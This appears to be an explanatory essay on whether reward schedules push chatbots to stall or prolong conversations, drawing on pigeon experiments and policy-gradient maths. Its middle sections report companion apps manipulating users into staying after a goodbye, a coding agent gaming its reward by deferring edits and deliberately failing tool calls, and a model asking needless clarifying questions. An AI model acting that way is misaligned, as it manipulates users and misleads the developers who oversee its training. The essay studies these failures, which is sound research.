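Developers can favour engagement when they choose which model to release, as well as through the reward used in training. Before release, OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and "usage patterns". In April 2025, some expert testers felt that a new model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in the test seemed to like it.

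Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a chatbot on ratings of single replies, with no reward for message count, then releases the version whose users send the most messages. Repeating this every month would gradually select for longer conversations. A company that did this could still truthfully say that it doesn't train its models to maximise time spent. To rule it out, one would have to know how the company chooses between versions as well as what it rewards.

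Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. They warn that retention is much harder to predict this way, but would like to train on it, among other signals, in future.

### Pressure to stay after a goodbye

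The most striking evidence that chatbots prolong conversations comes from tests of six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers checked 200 responses per app for attempts to make the user stay.

| App | Responses that pressed the user to stay |
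|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some claimed to need the user, and some hinted at something they hadn't yet said. A few described physically holding the user back.

The researchers then tested whether such messages keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and the chatbot gave a scripted reply. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.60 further messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The other four kinds of pressure each had a smaller effect than this, but a larger one than the polite farewell.

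Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every kind of pressure. Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. If training rewarded continued messages, all of these messages would count as successes, including one that called the chatbot creepy.

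In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 when the companion described grabbing the user's arm and 70 when it begged the user not to leave. After the hint it was 43, about the same as the 46 for a plain ending. If these answers predict what people do, training for long-term retention would discourage the grabbing and begging but not the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

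The study can't show that training caused the pressure. De Freitas and colleagues observed what the apps wrote but couldn't see how the companies made them. They leave open whether the pressure came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. A developer could tell a character to be clingy, and on some of these apps users write the characters themselves.

The differences between apps don't settle the question either. Flourish, which never pressed users to stay, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Its aims may explain its behaviour, but it is only one app. Chai had published its method for lengthening conversations two years earlier, yet it pressed users to stay least often of the other five apps. The audit didn't establish which method Chai was using by then, but the low rate still casts some doubt on using pressure at the goodbye as a measure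 of engagement training.

General-purpose chatbots can end their replies with similar hooks. In release notes for 16 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce teasers such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The notes don't explain what caused the teasers. Rewarding continued use would favour them, but so would training on ratings of single replies if raters like offers of more help. Single-reply training similarly taught the patient chatbot to ask several questions at once.

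### When users object to delay

People don't always reward a chatbot for taking longer. When Irvine and colleagues deliberately added one second to Chai's response time, conversations became 3% shorter, and adding two seconds made them 6% shorter. These users had no particular task to finish, and someone waiting for a chatbot to write a refund letter might be less patient.

Whether impatience removes the incentive to stall depends on how training uses the ratings. Suppose the five needless questions annoy the person enough to lower the letter's rating from 0.9 to 0.4. If training counts only the letter's rating, the chatbot now does better by hurrying. If training adds up all the ratings, the slow chatbot still scores higher, 2.7 to 1.7. Stalling would lower the total only if the letter's rating fell below −0.6.

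The risk that the person leaves is a stronger deterrent. One more question earns 0.3, but if the person then gives up, the chatbot loses the 0.9 it would have earned for the letter. The extra question raises the expected total reward only if the chance of leaving is less than one in three. A companion app with devoted users can therefore stall longer than a customer-service chatbot with irritated ones.

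Developers can also treat a follow-up message from a user as a bad sign. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on real users' responses and can release an updated version about every five hours. In one comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor counts fewer such messages as an improvement, whereas under a reward for continued use, any follow-up would count as a success.

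Cursor's agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if the developers hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

A hypothetical example shows why generous ratings would have helped. Suppose users accept a risky edit 40% of the time, which earns the agent +1, and reject it 60% of the time, which earns −1. The edit earns −0.2 on average and a question earns 0, so the agent should ask. If users rated bad edits less harshly, so that a rejection earned −0.5, the edit would earn +0.1 on average and the agent should make the edit. More positive ratings make delay less attractive in this example because the agent earns them by doing the work.

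Jackson and colleagues found a related problem with tool use. They had originally excluded from training any example with an incorrect tool call, so the agent learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task and thus avoid the penalty. The developers fixed this by counting incorrect calls as failures. In both cases, the agent gained by avoiding judgement, and rewarding ordinary work more would have reduced the incentive to do so.

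### Rewarding the result and charging for length

A clarifying question can also save time. A chatbot asked for a program to split a text file into words could first ask how to treat punctuation instead of guessing. This adds one turn to the conversation but may avoid several rounds of corrections. Penalising every turn would discourage such questions.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to reward useful questions without rewarding idle ones. They score a whole conversation once:

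reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

Task success measures the finished product, for example whether a program passes its tests. The middle term subtracts λ for each token the user has to read or write, up to a maximum of 1. The last term is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

The software scores a reply by simulating the next few turns several times, with another model acting as the user, and averaging the reward of the resulting conversations. In the text-file example, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the reply that guessed. The reply that asked a question scored much higher when the software looked two or three turns ahead, because it led to a correct program.

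Suppose the length penalty λ is 0.2 per 1,000 tokens. One conversation solves the task in 2,000 tokens and the judge gives it 0.6, for a total of 1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. Another reaches the same solution in 4,000 tokens and the judge gives it 0.8 because it is slightly livelier, for a total of 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.0. Because each conversation is scored only once, a more generous judge would raise both totals equally, and the shorter conversation would still score higher.

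In this example, the length penalty reaches its maximum at 5,000 tokens, so extending the conversation beyond that adds no further penalty. If the judge also rated longer conversations as more engaging, the chatbot would gain by continuing. The judge's score makes engagement a goal again, although it can add at most 1 point to a conversation of any length.

In simulated conversations about difficult maths problems, the best version of the trained model solved 16.5% of the problems using about 2,370 tokens per conversation, while the original model solved 11% using 3,400. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three chatbots. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the third chatbot, which was the original model with instructions to ask questions, and one complained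 that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

Participants had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether they would have finished in fewer with the trained model. It does show that a more interactive chatbot can take less of a person's time.

The trained model also asked more questions it didn't need to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28% of questions that were already clear, up from 10% for the original model. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%.

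## What schedules of reinforcement show about delay and persistence

Whether a chatbot gains by dragging out a refund letter depends on which events earn it a reward. Long before anyone trained a chatbot, psychologists were varying the *schedule of reinforcement* in animals, which is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward, based on their number or timing.

B. F. Skinner began studying schedules around 1930, after running short of home-made food pellets. Instead of rewarding his rats every time they pressed a bar, he rewarded only the first press after a minute had passed. To his surprise, the rats pressed more.

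Ferster and Skinner later recorded about 250 million responses over 70,000 hours for *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), mostly from pigeons pecking a lit key. They kept the birds hungry, usually starting at about 80% of their normal weight, and each reward was up to four seconds' access to grain. The table gives their definitions of the four basic schedules. The usual response patterns in it come from Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement and Response Patterns*, a textbook figure based on Skinner's data.

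| Schedule | What earns the reward | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses, such as 100 | A pause after the reward, then rapid responding |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around an average | Rapid and steady, with hardly any pauses |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A pause, then faster and faster responding |
| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around an average | Moderate and steady |

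### The pause after a reward

On a fixed-ratio schedule, the pause before an animal starts responding tends to grow with the amount of work required. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons paused for only a few seconds when they had to peck 40 times for food. At 120 pecks, some pauses lasted 10 minutes. At 875 pecks, one bird sometimes waited as long as six hours. Yet once a bird on the 120-peck schedule started, it pecked at full speed until the food came.

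This pause delays the start of the next run of pecks, not the end of the current one. It also makes the bird eat less often. At four pecks a second, 120 pecks take 30 seconds, so a bird that first waits 10 minutes eats about once every ten and a half minutes when it could eat nearly twice a minute.

Tiredness doesn't explain the pause well. Ferster and Skinner chose pecking partly because pigeons can keep it up for long periods without tiring. They also switched a bird from a variable ratio averaging 360 pecks to a fixed ratio of 360, which kept the average work per reward the same. By the third session, the bird was pausing after most rewards, and it pecked only 250 times in the last 70 minutes. The long pauses gradually disappeared when the variable schedule returned.

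One explanation for the pause is that a peck straight after a meal never earns food on a large fixed ratio, so eating comes to signal that pecking won't be rewarded. On a variable ratio, the next reward might be only a few pecks away. Later experiments found that the length of the pause also depends on how much work lies ahead, which makes it look more like procrastination.

An agent that maximises discounted reward has no such reason to procrastinate. It should do the next job now rather than later if the job will be worth more than the effort it takes, and otherwise never start. The pigeons' pauses are therefore poor evidence that a trained system would stall to collect praise, since the pigeons collected less food by pausing.

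### Paying by the clock, and paying for waiting

On a fixed-interval schedule, pausing doesn't delay the food as long as the bird is back at the key when the interval ends. Pecking faster before then doesn't bring the food sooner.

Ferster and Skinner tested how adding a required number of pecks to a timed reward schedule affects pigeons' pecking. They first rewarded a pigeon for its first peck after 45 minutes, then required ten pecks after the 45 minutes were up. Ten pecks take only a few seconds, so the change hardly affected how often a fast bird could eat. But after 290 hours on the new schedule, the bird reached a top rate of about 2.5 pecks a second. That rate fell to about 1.25 when they removed the extra requirement and rose again when they restored it. A second bird responded similarly at first, but its overall rate later declined.

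The first bird also pecked 3,300 and 4,200 times in two of the later intervals, although ten pecks at the right moment would have been enough. The repeated pecking earned no extra reward, and it didn't delay the food.

One reason animals respond faster on a ratio schedule, where reward depends on the number of responses, is that a burst of responses is likely to include the one that earns the reward. On an interval schedule, waiting longer after one response makes the next more likely to earn a reward. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, using rats and a modified interval schedule that removed the advantage of waiting. By the end of the first phase, rats on that schedule pressed a lever about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule. This fits the explanation, but in some earlier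 experiments ratio schedules still produced faster responding after researchers removed the advantage.

Researchers can also reward slowness directly, using *differential reinforcement of low rates*. A response earns a reward only if a set time has passed since the previous response, so a pigeon that pecks too soon has to start waiting again. According to Ferster and Skinner, animals on this schedule usually fill the wait with other behaviour, such as pacing around the box.

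This schedule gives the most direct reason to delay, whether or not ratings are generous. A rater would be using much the same rule if they gave a thumbs-up only to answers that took at least a minute, because slow answers seemed more careful.

### Three rating rules for the same assistant

The assistant in the earlier example files boxes of twelve receipts. Each filing or check takes half a minute. The assistant can work straight through, check each filing after making it, or wait half a minute before each filing. Working straight through takes 6 minutes per box, and either of the other methods takes 12.

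Suppose the person uses one of three rules:

- **Per step:** every step earns 1 point, whether it files a receipt or checks one.
- **Per minute:** the first step completed at least a minute after the last reward earns 2 points. The first minute runs from the start of the job.
- **Per completed task:** each finished box earns 12 points.

Working straight through earns 12 points for one box under every rule. The table shows how the other methods compare, without discounting. In its lower half, a new box arrives as soon as the old one is finished, and training counts all the praise earned in an hour.

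| What training counts | Straight through | With checks | With waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One box** | | | |
| Per step | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Per minute | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Per completed task | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **An hour of boxes** | | | |
| Per step | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Per minute | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Per completed task | 120 | 60 | 60 |

With a single box, a reward for each step favours padding the job with checks, and a reward for each minute favours anything that makes the job last longer. A reward for completion gives no reason to stall, and gives a reason to hurry only if the discount factor γ is below 1.

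When more boxes follow, payment for completion favours working straight through by two to one. Payment per minute rewards all three methods equally. Payment per step discourages waiting, but a check earns as much as a filing.

Rewarding the assistant for each completed box works like a fixed-ratio schedule that counts newly filed receipts. If the person instead gave 12 points after every twelfth step of any kind, the assistant could reach the count by checking. Ferster and Skinner didn't have this problem, because pecking was all they wanted from the birds. A designer who bases rewards on the number of messages or tool calls can easily end up rewarding activity that doesn't advance the task.

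If only steps at least a minute apart earned a reward, waiting would be the best method in both halves of the table. At 2 points a step, the assistant would earn 24 points for one box or 120 in an hour by waiting, and nothing by working straight through or adding checks.

### When the next task takes time to arrive

The hour of boxes example has no gap between tasks. If the next box takes six minutes to arrive, checking again earns more under payment per step. Working straight through earns 12 points every 12 minutes, or 1 point a minute, while checking every receipt earns 24 points every 18 minutes, or 1.33 a minute. Under payment for completion, working straight through still earns more, at 1 point a minute compared with 0.67.

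Rats also keep working at a task longer when restarting it means a longer wait. In *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, rats pressed a lever for food, and each reward required more presses than the one before. A second lever reset the requirement, but the rats then had to wait before they could work again. They most often worked for about 25 seconds before resetting when the wait was 10 seconds, and for about 40 seconds when it was 60.

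The rats' behaviour suggests that the gap between tasks matters, as well as whether another task follows, although the rats weren't delaying the end of a task to collect praise. For an AI system, the gap matters only if training takes it into account, for example by using reward per minute or by discounting rewards for the time spent waiting.

### Behaviour that outlasts its reward

An animal rewarded only some of the time usually keeps responding longer after the rewards stop than one rewarded every time. This is called the *partial-reinforcement extinction effect*, where "extinction" means the fading of a response that is no longer rewarded.

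Ferster and Skinner trained a pigeon on a variable ratio averaging 110 pecks, and it made about 3,000 more pecks at nearly its usual rate after the food stopped. Another, trained on an average of 173, made about 5,000. By contrast, when they switched a pigeon from food for every peck to food for every 50th, it soon slowed so much that 50 pecks took about 15 minutes. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the birds had different training histories and the last one was still getting some food.

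Part of the explanation may be that an animal used to going unrewarded takes longer to notice that rewards have stopped. If every peck has always produced food, a single failure suggests that something has changed. If each peck has a 1 in 110 chance of producing food, a bird would go 330 pecks without food about 5% of the time by chance. But the first pigeon kept up its pace for about nine times that many pecks, so reasonable uncertainty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

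The effect predicts repeated behaviour more than delay. If an assistant learned the same way, it might keep adding cheerful remarks long after people stopped praising them. The remarks would delay the filing only if they took time away from it.

Animal trainers can use this persistence by thinning out rewards, but they have to do it gradually. To raise a pigeon's fixed ratio, Ferster and Skinner added five or ten pecks at a time and waited several sessions before adding more. If the bird began to take long pauses, they lowered the ratio again. A large jump from rewarding every peck could make the bird stop responding before it earned enough food to keep going.

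### Why thinner praise can have the opposite effect on software

Many models of learning work by correcting a prediction. The entry on reinforcement learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the simplest version:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the predicted reward, r is the reward received, and α sets how far the prediction moves towards r. Suppose α is 0.1, praise is worth 1, and silence is worth 0. An assistant praised for every cheerful remark comes to predict 1. If the person praises only one remark in four, the prediction settles around 0.25.

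Suppose the praise now stops, and the assistant has another option with a predicted reward of 0.2. Each unpraised remark reduces the prediction for remarks by a tenth. The prediction falls below 0.2 after 16 unpraised remarks if it starts at 1, but after only three if it starts at 0.25. An assistant that always chose the option with the higher prediction would therefore give up sooner after less frequent praise, whereas animals usually persist longer after less frequent rewards.

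The outcome also depends on how the software treats missing ratings. Suppose people can rate a reply from one to five stars. They give a cheerful reply five stars a quarter of the time and a rude reply one star a quarter of the time, and otherwise leave no rating. The table shows the average score that a reward model would learn to predict.

| Treatment of a missing rating | Cheerful remark | Rude remark |
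|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Counts as a neutral 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Left out of the data | 5 | 1 |

If missing ratings count as 0, the cheerful remark scores worse than a dull reply that people always rate two stars. If they count as neutral, the remark's score is higher but still falls as praise becomes rarer. If the software leaves them out, the score stays at 5 however rarely people rate the remark, as long as those who do give it five stars. The remark may then persist, but only because the software ignores the missing ratings.

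None of these treatments is always right. Some of the dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' experiments stayed silent to show that a move was wrong, while a chatbot user may not have noticed the rating button.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Pigeons eventually get full, so Ferster and Skinner had to limit how much their birds ate in a session, and they didn't use a bird that was above its target weight. Satiety would therefore limit how long a pigeon kept repeating a rewarded loop. An assistant trained to maximise total praise has no such limit unless a designer builds one in.

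Animals also keep track of time. In one of Ferster and Skinner's experiments, a light on the key worked as a clock during each fixed interval, and the birds pecked faster as the reward approached. When the researchers ran the clock backwards, the pecking pattern reversed too. A trained system can time its work this way only if its input contains information about time, as Pardo and colleagues showed with their Last Moment problem.

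The reward is also less certain in animals than in artificial agents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that animals draw on several learning and memory processes, and that it isn't settled whether they reduce good and bad outcomes to a single number. A designer chooses the number an artificial agent maximises. If that number is the score for one reply, a schedule that makes pigeons work for hours is no reason to expect the agent to prolong a conversation.

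Animals keep learning during an experiment, but a chatbot's underlying model is often fixed between training rounds. If everyone stopped praising its cheerful remarks today, it would keep making them until the developer changed the model or its instructions. This could look like the persistence of a pigeon trained on a variable-ratio schedule, even if people had praised every remark during training. To test for extinction, a researcher would have to keep training the model after the praise stopped and count how many updates it took for the remarks to fade.

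### Schedules that act on the user

A chatbot can also reward the person using it. Suppose someone keeps asking for jokes and finds about one in five funny. The funny jokes then reward the requests on roughly a variable-ratio schedule. If people react to this uncertainty as pigeons do, the person might keep asking, even though the chatbot learned from ratings of single replies and has no incentive to prolong the conversation.

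*BEP-IM*, a proposed scheme for rewarding people whose vehicles collect data, draws on the principle that occasional rewards sustain behaviour better than constant ones. But that principle doesn't establish whether chatbot users who get a mixture of good and bad replies will keep trying or leave.

Long conversations alone can't show whether rewards are acting on the user or the system. To test the effect on users, a researcher could keep the chatbot's model fixed and compare people who get good jokes at regular intervals with people who get the same number at unpredictable intervals. To test the effect on the system, the researcher could train two copies of the model, one on ratings of single replies and one on total praise over a conversation, and see whether the second does more to prolong conversations with similar users.

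The two effects could also strengthen each other. If a developer rewarded the chatbot for every further message, and users sent more messages when good jokes were unpredictable, the chatbot could learn to withhold some of its good jokes. De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion could keep people chatting after they said goodbye by hinting that it had more to say, but they tested single messages, not a schedule of rewards.

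## Superstitious conditioning and the repetition of whatever was praised

Ferster and Skinner's pigeons had to peck for their food, but a reward may also strengthen a behaviour that didn't cause it, which psychologists call *superstitious conditioning*. If the filing assistant happens to make a cheerful remark just before someone praises its filing, it may go on making cheerful remarks, even if it is myopic.

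### Skinner's pigeons

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes how hungry pigeons behaved when food arrived regardless of what they did. Skinner kept the birds at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A food hopper swung into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly on how often each occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

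Skinner thought that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time food came. This works best when the feedings are close together, because a bird that has just eaten is usually still near the hopper and behaving much as before. After a longer wait it may be doing something else, and each unrewarded repetition weakens the habit. Skinner found an interval of 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although one bird with an established habit kept it up when he extended the interval to two minutes.

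Another bird, fed once a minute, came to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hopping returned when he restarted the food. He then let the hopping die out a second time and restarted the food again. The bird began walking around the cage and never hopped again, which could happen if chance determines which habit forms.

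### Accidental learning or foraging?

Later researchers recorded pigeons' behaviour more systematically and found less variety. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at varying times that averaged 8 seconds. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. As the next meal approached, each bird settled into one activity, and all four eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening.

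Accidental learning is hard to reconcile with how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, which was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. Accidental reward should have strengthened that habit, yet they abruptly stopped and began to peck. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having pecked in none of the earlier ones. Pigeons peck when they eat, so expecting food may have been enough to trigger the pecking, though Staddon and Simmelhag didn't think this could explain every case.

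Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, reused Skinner's 15-second interval. Their first four birds behaved almost identically. They often circled away after eating, then returned to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. Many of the rituals Skinner described look like parts of this routine. The researchers then ran three tests, with four birds in each, in which accidental learning should have produced different results from a built-in routine.

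| What the researchers did | What accidental learning predicts | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Taught two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then gave food regardless | They keep pecking or turning | Both habits faded quickly and the wall routine replaced them |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted it | New habits may appear | They went back to the wall routine |
| Withheld food if the bird stayed near the hopper | They stay away from the wall | All four began the wall routine; one kept it up, one soon dropped it and two did it less over time |

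Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's normal search for food. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled instead, much as they might when feeding on the ground. Rewards still made some difference. Birds that had learned to turn kept moving around more than the others, and withholding food reduced the wall routine in three of the four birds. The experiments therefore cast doubt on Skinner's explanation of the rituals but not on the general principle that rewards strengthen behaviour.

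Skinner stood by his observation, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration and that food every 20 seconds would soon produce "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography". In *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, Ono (1990) questions whether the later studies count as replications of Skinner's, since they focused on how birds behaved once their behavior had settled. This objection applies less to Timberlake and Lucas, whose first birds took up the wall routine within two sessions.

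The original evidence was also thin. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the only measurements in Skinner's paper are a record of one bird's steps. They add that pigeons trained to peck a key for food often peck much less, sometimes hardly at all, once the food comes whether or not they peck. If accidental reward were powerful, it should have kept them pecking.

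### People with levers and buttons

In a controlled study from 1987, Koichi Ono gave 20 students three levers to operate. Rewards arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed or varying times, whatever the students did. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that only three of the 20 (15%) developed consistent superstitious behaviour. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. Accidental rewards may therefore produce rituals in some people, but most of these students didn't develop one.

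Even those three might not have learned in the way Skinner described. People form theories about what works, so someone who keeps pulling a lever may be following one instead of responding automatically to reward. In another experiment that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, people saw the word "good" or "bad" on a screen at times they couldn't influence. When "bad" rarely or never appeared, those who had to keep it away were most confident that they had found a way to control the words.

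Real rewards can also reinforce a useless action. Catania and Cutts gave people two buttons, only one of which ever earned anything, and most people pressed both. People stopped pressing the useless button when the researchers added a delay after each switch between buttons, so that pressing it could no longer be followed immediately by a reward for pressing the other. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that something other than accidental reward might explain this. TAMER can also reinforce useless actions because it is designed to spread the credit for each rating across several recent actions.

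### An algorithm that strengthens whatever it tried

Skinner's explanation may not fit pigeons very well, but it closely describes some learning algorithms. Suppose the filing assistant can confirm each receipt with "Done!" or "Filed.", and the person gives +1 for either. The assistant stores a preference for each phrase, and both start at 0. A formula called *softmax* turns the gap d between the two preferences into the chance p of choosing "Done!":

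p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A basic policy-gradient method then adjusts the preferences after every reply. It raises the preference for the phrase it used by

α × (r − b) × (1 − the chance of choosing that phrase)

and lowers the other preference by the same amount. Here α is the step size, r is the reward and b is the baseline.

If α is 1, there is no baseline and the assistant happens to choose "Done!" first, the preferences become +0.5 and −0.5. That gap of 1 raises the chance of "Done!" from 50% to 73%. If the assistant had chosen "Filed." first, the chance of "Done!" would have fallen to 27%. The two first choices are equally likely, so the average chance of "Done!" is still 50%.

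The expected change in the gap is zero at every later step too. The assistant chooses "Done!" with probability p, which widens the gap by 2(1 − p), and otherwise the gap shrinks by 2p:

p × 2(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2p = 0

But a single assistant doesn't follow the average, because each round of praise makes it more likely to repeat the choice that was praised. If it chooses "Done!" five times in a row, the chance of "Done!" rises from 50% to 73%, 82%, 87%, 90% and finally 91%. As a result, 47% of assistants would use one phrase for all of their first five replies, compared with 6% if the chance had stayed at 50%. Half of the assistants that repeat one phrase would say "Done!" and half "Filed.", although nobody prefers either.

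After n praised uses of one phrase, the chance of the other is roughly 1/(2n), which shrinks slowly enough that the assistant will eventually try it if training continues. If the chance of "Done!" has reached 91%, one praised "Filed." would bring it back down to 63%. But after 1,000 praised uses of "Done!", the chance of trying "Filed." is only about 1 in 2,000 per reply, and training may well end first.

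A baseline of 1 removes the problem, because r − b is then 0 and praise for either phrase changes nothing. Without a baseline, the direction of the first update depends on whether the person is generous or harsh. If the person gave −1 for both phrases, the chance of repeating the first choice would fall to 27%, so the assistant would probably try the other phrase next. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which phrase is best, but it can change what the assistant learns from a limited number of tries.

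Baselines also help when one option really is better. Suppose "Filed." earns 1.0 and "Done!" earns 0.9. Without a baseline, the first update moves the gap between them by 1.0 towards "Filed." or by 0.9 towards "Done!", depending on which phrase the assistant tries. On average, the gap moves by 0.05 towards "Filed.", which chance can easily outweigh. With a baseline of 0.95, it moves by 0.05 towards "Filed." whichever phrase the assistant tries.

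### Settling on the worse option

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) showed that a low baseline can make an agent settle permanently on a worse action. The agent chose between one action that always gave a reward of 1 and another that always gave 0. The researchers set the baseline to −1, which has the same effect as adding 1 to both rewards. The agent learned by *natural policy gradient*, a variant of policy gradient that takes larger steps after actions it rarely chooses. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the agent settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

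Chung and colleagues also proved that with any fixed baseline below zero, this method has some chance of choosing the worse action forever. They proved a more favourable result for the plain method about reaching the best action. A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure even for the natural version, because every update then favours the better action.

Researchers usually explain baselines as a way to reduce random variation in the updates. To test whether baselines have other effects, Chung and colleagues used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and started the agent with a strong preference for the worst one. They calculated the baseline that gives the least variation, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which give the same variation as each other. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With the lower baseline and the least-variation baseline,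 some runs got stuck on the action with a reward of 0.7. Underestimating the usual reward was therefore worse than overestimating it by the same amount.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with the *committal rate*, which is how fast the chance of doing anything else shrinks if an agent keeps trying one action. The rate is 1 if that chance shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t tries, and 2 if it shrinks in proportion to 1/t². An agent with a rate of 1 will eventually try something else because the sum of 1/t grows without limit, but an agent with a rate of 2 may never do so because the sum of 1/t² is finite. The paper finds that natural policy gradient can reliably reach the best policy if the baseline is the reward the agent currently expects.

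GRPO's group average works as a baseline in language-model training, but it can't remove a mannerism that the scores really do favour.

### When familiar places look best

Generous ratings can also make an agent repeat itself because of what it assumes about places it hasn't been. Knox and Stone found this when they returned to the continuing version of the grid where people taught a robot to find water, with γ at 0.99. Some people taught the usual VI-TAMER robot, and others taught one with the weaker planner from the pit experiment. That planner simulated routes of up to 40 moves from the robot's current square, so it updated nearby squares far more often than distant ones.

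| | Whole grid updated | Mostly nearby squares updated |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 22 | 19 |
| Median moves before first reaching the water | 70 | 250 |
| Mean moves before first reaching the water | 93 | 272 |

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The second robot was also much less likely to reach the water ten times within the session's 450 moves (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that the cause was positive ratings combined with starting values of zero. If ratings average +0.2 per move, a robot that keeps collecting them has an expected discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. A square not yet included in its planning still has a value of 0, so the robot tends to stay where it has already been, and its planning then concentrates on those squares even more. If the ratings averaged −0.2, familiar squares would have lower values than unfamiliar ones, which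 would favor exploration.

Maps of the robots' estimates support this explanation. The researchers replayed four training sessions to both planners, so that each learned from the same moves and ratings. Under the second planner, many squares far from the robot's path still had their starting value of 0. The trainers could only rate moves that the robot made, so they couldn't teach it that going to the water was worthwhile until it got near the water.

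The second planner also made fewer updates, typically about 600 per move compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains much, because the number of possible routes quadruples with each extra move, and four times as many updates would have let the robot search less than one move further ahead.

Making the task continuing removed the incentive to put off finishing but didn't solve this problem. Robots in a third group used the second planner in the episodic version and performed about the same. The continuing version may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the 11 robots in that version that found the shortest route early, four later went back to a slower one, compared with seven of nine in the episodic version (p = 0.09).

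One remedy would be to start with high estimates for unfamiliar squares, but the robot might then explore so much that it ignored its trainer's feedback for a long time, which could frustrate the trainer. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average rating instead, though they didn't test this. Much like the baseline in the "Done!" example, it would keep ordinary praise from counting as unusually good.

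### Words that raters like

Language models have mannerisms, such as ChatGPT's fondness for the word "delve". An accidental habit should differ between training runs, just as half of the assistants came to say "Done!" and half "Filed." If separately trained models pick up the same habit, something in their data or rewards probably favours it. Timberlake and Lucas likewise took the fact that their birds behaved alike as evidence against accidental learning.

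*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overuses and that had become much more common in scientific abstracts. The researchers had the impression that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama models overuse many of the same words, although they hadn't checked this systematically. If they are right, chance is unlikely to explain why the models favor those words.

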